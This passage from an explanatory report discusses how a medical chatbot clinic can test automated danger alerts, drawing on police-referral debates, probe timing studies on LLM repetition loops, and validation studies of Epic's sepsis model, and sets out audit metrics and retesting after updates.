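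A case in Brazil shows how serious the consequences can be for the person reported. According to a news report that Rijo describes, police arrested a 36-year-old farmer accused of spending two months discussing with ChatGPT how to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. OpenAI presents the case as an example of referrals disrupting violence. The farmer's lawyer denies his guilt and objects that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

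The referral may have saved a child's life, but nobody can know what the father would have done. The lawyer's objection has merit either way. A sentence that looks like a plan may be an answer to the chatbot's question, so police need to see both sides of the conversation, just as the clinic's nurse needs to see the model's reply.

The threshold formula used for the clinic, p > C/(e·L), makes the disagreement over police referrals more precise. Suppose a killing is 10,000 times as bad as a needless police visit, and a visit prevents a quarter of the killings that would otherwise follow. Referral is then worthwhile once the probability of a killing exceeds 1/(0.25 × 10,000), or 1 in 2,500. At that threshold, each attack prevented could involve police visits to thousands of people who would never have hurt anyone.

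Many people would reject that result, and they can do so without valuing life any less. Some visits end in injury or detention, which raises C. Officers who receive thousands of weak reports investigate each one less thoroughly, which lowers e. A police visit is also better compared with milder responses than with doing nothing. A conversation with a crisis worker might prevent some of the same attacks and burden everyone else much less.

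### Whether users stop confiding

People who fear a visit from the police may not tell the chatbot their worst thoughts, and it then cannot direct them to help. How much this matters depends on how many people hold back and how much escalation helps the rest.

In a hypothetical example, 100 people in danger would tell a chatbot about it, and 20 of them would get effective help through the crisis numbers it displays. If having a trained counsellor contact them raises the success rate from 20% to 40%, more people get help overall as long as fewer than half stop confiding in the chatbot. If a police visit raises the rate only to 25%, the advantage disappears once a fifth stop confiding.

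None of OpenAI's published referral figures measure this effect. The company could look for it by comparing how often users mention suicide or violence before and after it announces a new policy, although news events would also affect the numbers. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to any particular measures, and it did not promise to publish referral counts by country or the number of chats it ends automatically.

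A clinic is in a better position, because patients who describe symptoms usually want medical help. The clinic should tell them at the start that staff may read their messages and phone them if something looks dangerous. The pregnant woman would probably welcome that call. A patient who writes about suicide or violence at home may not, and the clinic should ask in advance which number is safe to call and whether staff may leave a message.

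## Testing whether alarms come in time and lead to action

The clinic has a detector, thresholds, override rules and nurses on duty, but it doesn't yet know whether they work together. A high AUROC isn't enough to establish that they do, because a detector can rank cases well yet miss most of the dangerous ones when false alarms have to be rare, as McKenzie and colleagues' results showed.

AUROC also ignores timing. When a detector scores a case repeatedly, evaluators often keep only the highest score. An alarm raised after a patient has collapsed then counts as much as one raised the day before.

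### Scoring alarms against the start of a failure

De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, tested the timing of alarms on repetition loops, a failure with a clear starting point in which a model repeats a phrase or pattern until it reaches its length limit. Three open models, Apertus, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, wrote ten answers to each of 3,630 prompts. Claude Sonnet 5 marked where each loop began, and human reviewers checked every labelled test answer that had reached the limit. In the main test, 3% to 9% of answers looped, depending on the model.

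The method has three steps:

1. On one set of answers, find the lowest threshold at which no more than a chosen share of healthy answers raise an alarm. This share is the error budget, set at 5% in the main test.
2. Keep that threshold fixed, run the detector on new answers and record the first token that crosses it.
3. Calculate lead = position of the first alarm − position of the loop's first token. A negative lead is a warning and a positive one is a late detection.

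The team tested ordinary probes and adapted probes. Adapted probes are trained together with small additions to the model's layers and need a second pass through those layers. The table gives the median lead at two error budgets.

| Model and probe | AUROC | First alarm before the loop, 5% budget | Median lead, 5% budget | Median lead, 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, ordinary | 0.999 | 66% | 172 tokens early | 38 late |
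| Apertus, adapted | 0.998 | 72% | 232 early | 44 late |
| Llama, ordinary | 0.999 | 59% | 137 early | 250 late |
| Llama, adapted | 0.995 | 58% | 182 early | 414 late |
| Mistral, ordinary | 0.992 | 26% | 108 late | 300 late |
| Mistral, adapted | 0.995 | 39% | 44 late | 140 late |

The AUROCs differ by less than 0.01, yet at the 5% budget the typical alarm came early on two models and late on the third. At the 1% budget, it came late on all three. A rule based only on length matched the probes on AUROC. It raised an alarm on the last token of any answer that reached the length limit. Every loop reaches that limit, so the rule's AUROC was above 0.998, even though its alarms came about 3,000 tokens or more too late.

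De Negri and colleagues also altered the scores of three Apertus probes in two ways, neither of which changed AUROC. Only 1% to 2% of first alarms came before the loop when they kept just the highest score in each answer, compared with about 95% when they shuffled the scores within each answer. Someone who compares detectors by AUROC alone could therefore choose one that rarely warns in time.

On programming and medical prompts that the team had kept out of training, Llama's ordinary probe warned before only 20% of loops, even though its AUROC rounded to 1.000. Its false-alarm rate on these prompts was 0.3%, far below the 5% budget, so the fixed threshold was probably too strict for them. A lower threshold might have given earlier warnings.

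### How far loops resemble danger to people

Unlike a loop, which begins in the model's output, the pregnant woman's danger is already in her message. A probe can score that message before the reply starts, so a lead measured in tokens matters little in her case. It matters more when a model drifts into harmful advice partway through a long answer. Even then, for a model that writes 50 tokens a second, a lead of 137 to 232 tokens is only about three to five seconds, which is enough time for software to stop the answer but not for a nurse to read it.

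Loops are also easier to label than dangerous messages. Reviewers confirmed 97% to 99% of Claude's loop verdicts, while physicians often disagree about which messages are dangerous and would find it even harder to agree on when a danger began. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually started after the point where healthy answers ended, so the probes may have partly detected answer length.

The lead times therefore don't apply to a clinic, but a clinic can use the same method if it replaces the start of the loop with its own deadline. Two deadlines are useful. The first is when staff would have acted without the trigger, which shows whether the alarm adds anything. The second is the latest point at which treatment can still prevent serious harm.

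### The Epic Sepsis Model

The choice of deadline changed the test results for one of the most widely used warning systems in US hospitals. Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released its first sepsis model in 2018. The model scored each patient's risk from 0 to 100 several times an hour, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, substantially worse than the developer had reported. At an alert threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). Only about 12% of the alerts were correct. The model identified just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, the group an alert could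 have helped most.

Part of the disagreement with Epic was about definitions. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports one researcher's view that Epic's analysis was not wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes, which are imprecise about timing. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reports Epic's objection that the study used a low threshold, which produces more false alarms. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but missed more than 67% of the cases, and it could not have changed the AUROC.

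In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested how well the model predicted sepsis before doctors already suspected it. They analysed 77,582 hospital stays, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and counted only scores from before a cut-off, which they moved to earlier points in the stay. They treated the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians had recognised the danger.

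| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before clinicians acted | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. Antibiotics were one of the model's inputs, so its score could rise because a doctor had already acted. This doesn't explain the whole fall in AUROC. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used no clinicians' orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, probably because less information is available early in a stay. A lactate test, the first order in 47% of cases, may also have been a precaution rather than a sign that the doctor suspected sepsis. But the result gives no evidence that the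 model warned doctors of cases they had not recognised.

The clinic could make the same mistake. If its probe reads the whole conversation, including a nurse's message that an ambulance is on the way, it will probably give a high score to an emergency that staff are already handling. So the test should count only scores from before anyone acted.

Epic's second version, released in 2022, did much better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient visits in four health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92. When they counted only scores from before clinicians acted, the range was still 0.80 to 0.90. But the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because the model gives no reliable score that early. At Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis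 cases, so a threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases would have caught about 42% of all cases there.

Even this version can look much worse when each alert is judged separately. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) covered 31,951 stays in three Boston-area hospitals that had not tuned the model to their own patients. Judged by each patient's highest score, the model had an AUROC of 0.86 and gave 6 false alerts for every true one. Judged every hour on whether its recent score predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, it had an AUROC of 0.62 and gave 24 false alerts for every true one. Muting further alerts for eight hours after each alarm lowered the AUROC to 0.53. An early false alarm could silence a later warning closer to the sepsis.

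The official time of onset can also be a poor deadline for an alarm. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read case histories and would have started antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patient met the standard definition of sepsis. An alarm 5 hours before official onset could therefore come 2 hours after many doctors would have started treatment.

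### Testing the whole chain

The clinic can test its trigger in four stages, each of which includes more of the chain from danger to help.

The first stage is silent running, in which the software scores real conversations and records every alert it would have sent, while staff work as usual without seeing them. This lets the clinic measure alarm rates and timing before the alarms can influence outcomes. In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues point out that when a system is already in service, an alert may prompt doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that later count as evidence of sepsis. The model would then look more accurate than it is.

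Silent running must not leave emergencies unattended. A physician from outside the service should read the flagged conversations promptly and step in if a patient still needs help, as the Melbourne researchers did when they called the emergency team themselves. The record should show what had happened before the physician intervened. If the clinic can't provide a physician, it should run the software on old conversations instead.

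Next, the clinic tests the complete live system with invented cases. Physicians who haven't seen the training data should write them, along with harmless messages that use similar words. Software sends them at different hours, in each language the service supports, and at the beginning and end of long chats. Even if none of n cases fails, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n, which is 5% after 60 cases and 1% after 300. Invented emergencies may also be clearer than real ones, so these tests are better at finding broken connections than at measuring how well the detector works.

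Drills then include the responders in the test. The clinic should run some at its busiest hour, when both nurses already have a case, and ask an actor to play a patient who is reluctant to go to hospital. Organisers should stop a drill before it takes an ambulance or a bed from someone else, and cancel it if a real alert is waiting.

The last step is to introduce the trigger in stages or at random. Allan and colleagues write that research still needs to compare automated with conventional escalation, so the clinic cannot assume either is better. If several clinics plan to adopt the trigger, they can draw lots to decide the order they start in. The clinics still waiting serve as a comparison over the same period, and no clinic has to hide an alert it believes is correct.

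The number of cases a trial needs depends on the outcome measured. If the trigger raises the share of dangerous cases that get timely help from 43% to 60%, a trial that randomises individual patients needs about 130 dangerous cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A service with 6,000 conversations a day, 0.5% of them dangerous, would have enough cases for both groups in nine days. If the outcome is serious harm, and the trigger reduces it from 4% to 3% of dangerous cases, the trial needs about 5,300 cases in each group for the same chance of detecting the change, which is nearly a year of traffic.

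Randomising whole clinics takes more cases, because patients at the same clinic tend to have similar results. The number grows by a factor of roughly

1 + (cases per clinic − 1) × share of variation that lies between clinics

If a trial randomizes whole clinics, with 50 cases in each, and 2% of the variation in outcomes is between clinics, it needs about twice as many cases as a trial that randomizes individual patients. Large differences between hospitals were one reason the MERIT trial, which included 23 hospitals, was inconclusive. A single clinic should therefore measure whether help arrives in time and leave the measurement of serious harm to larger trials.

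### Measures and a worked audit

Hospitals have a common standard for this kind of record. *Recommended guidelines for monitoring, reporting, and conducting research on medical emergency team* (Peberdy, Cretikos and Abella, 2007) lists the data response teams should collect, in the "Utstein style" first used for cardiac arrests. A later consensus, *Quality metrics for the evaluation of Rapid Response Systems*, proposes ten measures, which cover cardiac arrests and whether staff could have prevented them, how promptly staff escalated, and whether patients who stay on the ward have a written treatment plan. Hospitals should also report whether patients can call the team themselves.

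The equivalent for the clinic is one record per case with the time of each step, the reason for any alert, the responder, the action taken and the patient's condition afterwards. The clinic should also record dangerous cases that never produced an alert, because otherwise it will repeat the error of the hospital studies that left out patients for whom nobody called.

Suppose an audit covers 20,000 conversations, 100 of them dangerous. The detector flags 90 of the dangerous ones and 210 harmless ones. Software passes 60 of the dangerous cases and 100 of the harmless ones to the nurses, who answer 45 of the dangerous cases and 75 of the harmless ones within the one-hour limit.

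| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Dangerous cases flagged ÷ all dangerous cases | 90/100 = 90% |
| Alarms per 1,000 conversations | Flags ÷ conversations × 1,000 | 300/20,000 × 1,000 = 15 |
| Positive predictive value | Dangerous cases flagged ÷ all flags | 90/300 = 30% |
| Missed-activation rate | Dangerous cases flagged without a timely call ÷ dangerous cases flagged | 30/90 = 33% |
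| Unanswered calls | Calls not answered in time ÷ all calls | 40/160 = 25% |
| Overrides later judged wrong | Wrong overrides ÷ overrides reviewed | 7/35 = 20% |
| Time to action | Time of first action − time of first crossing | Median about 1 hour |
| Timely help | Dangerous cases answered in time ÷ all dangerous cases | 45/100 = 45% |

Of the 100 patients in danger, 55 got no timely help, and the detector had missed only 10 of those 55. The detector is still good by the usual standards. Its sensitivity is 90% and its false-positive rate is about 1%, so its AUROC is probably 0.94 or higher.

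The median time to action depends on which cases the clinic includes. Among the 45 dangerous cases that nurses answered in time, the median might be 12 minutes. But half of the 90 flagged patients waited longer than an hour or never got a response, so the median for all 90 is about an hour. A clinic that leaves out unanswered cases can appear faster by not answering the difficult ones.

According to the records, 30 flagged emergencies never reached a nurse. The second check cleared 14, a muting rule blocked 9 because the patient had recently had another alert, and standing overrides stopped 7. Nurses received another 15 but did not answer them within the hour.

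A perfect detector would raise the number of patients helped in time only from 45 to 50 if the later steps still lost the same share of emergencies. Passing on every flag would raise it to about 67 if nurses still answered three-quarters of calls, but calls would rise from 160 to 300, and nurses might answer a smaller share. The clinic should start with the muting rule and the overrides. If it can pass on those 16 emergencies without adding many false alarms, about 12 more patients would get timely help.

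Harm averted is the hardest measure, because it requires an estimate of what would have happened without the trigger:

harm averted per 1,000 conversations = harm per 1,000 without the trigger − harm per 1,000 with it

Only a comparison group can supply the first figure. Until the clinic has one, it can make a rough estimate from the costs used to set its thresholds:

net benefit = dangerous cases answered in time × e × L − calls answered × C

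With the invented values for contact from a nurse (e = 0.5, L = 1,000 and C = 10), this gives 45 × 500 − 120 × 10 = 21,300 units. The estimate is probably too high because some of the 45 patients would have found help anyway.

### Finding the cases that raised no alarm

The audit assumed that 100 conversations were dangerous. In practice, the clinic has to search for the 10 that the detector missed among 19,700 unflagged conversations. A random sample of 500 would probably contain none of them. Finding none would still be compatible with up to 3 in 500 unflagged conversations being dangerous, or about 118 missed emergencies.

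It is more efficient to sample heavily where misses are likely. Suppose 1,700 of the unflagged conversations scored just below the threshold and 18,000 scored lower. Physicians read 850 from the first group and 900 from the second, chosen at random within each. To estimate the total, the clinic scales up the misses found in each group:

estimated misses = sum over groups of (misses found × conversations in group ÷ conversations read)

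If the physicians find 4 misses in the first group and none in the second, the estimate is 4 × 1,700/850 = 8 misses. But the second group could still contain up to about 60 misses, even after a review of 900 low-scoring conversations finds none. With 68 misses, the detector's sensitivity would be 90/158, or 57%, instead of about 92%. The clinic should publish this range and keep adding new samples each month.

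The physicians should read flagged and unflagged conversations in mixed order, without seeing the scores or the model's answers. Otherwise they may judge an ambiguous message harmless because its score is low.

A second method is to identify patients who needed emergency care within 48 hours of writing to the service and check whether their conversations raised an alarm. If physicians find a recognisable danger in 40 of these conversations and the detector flagged 34, its estimated sensitivity is 85%, with a plausible range of about 71% to 93%. This method takes far less reading than a random search, but it leaves out people who never reached care. Once alerts are live, it also overstates sensitivity, because an alert can itself send a patient to hospital. The clinic should therefore use this method while the detector is running silently, or among patients at clinics where alerts have not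 yet started.

The clinic can find further misses by reviewing complaints, calls from relatives, uses of the button for requesting a person, and conversations that a text classifier scores highly but the probe does not. These cases show what kind of danger the detector overlooks, but not how often it does so. The clinic can use some of them for retraining and should keep the rest for the next test.

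### What to test again after a change

A threshold that works for one model or one group of patients may fail for another. The health systems that Wong and colleagues studied in 2026 would have needed thresholds ranging from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale to catch 60% of sepsis cases with the second version of Epic's model. A hospital that copied another's threshold could have missed many more cases or overwhelmed its staff with alarms.

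An update to a language model can change its activations even if its answers look the same. The clinic therefore has to repeat the tests for anything the update could affect.

| What changed | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The model's weights | Sensitivity, false-positive rate and timing at the old threshold; whether the answers still miss dangers that the probe detects; planted cases; then silent running |
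| The instructions to the model, numerical precision or hardware | The probe's verdict on each stored test case, followed by planted cases |
| The probe, threshold, second check or muting rule | Missed dangers, alarms per 1,000 conversations and the nurses' workload |
| Patient groups or languages | Sensitivity and false alarms in the new group, with new labelled cases |
| Staff, opening hours, phones or outside services | Drills that continue until the patient has an examination |

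Overall accuracy can hide a damaging change. Suppose the old and new versions each catch 90 of 100 stored emergencies, but the new version misses 6 that the old one caught and catches 6 that the old one missed. Sensitivity is still 90%. If all 6 newly missed cases are overdoses, the clinic shouldn't release the update until it has corrected the problem or added a fixed rule for overdoses.

The safest way to change versions of a trigger is to run both for a time. The hospitals in the 2026 study kept Epic's old model scoring patients in the background after the new one took over the alerts. The clinic should do the reverse and let the old trigger keep sending alerts while the new one runs silently. It should write down beforehand what result would stop the release, such as the new trigger missing any emergency that requires an immediate call.

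If the clinic runs an open model on its own computers, it can also keep the old version only as a detector and use the new one to write answers. This takes more computation, but updates to the answering model can't affect the probe. A clinic that rents its model from a company may not control when the model changes. It should ask for notice of updates, run its planted cases every day and have a text classifier ready to take over if the probe's scores suddenly shift.
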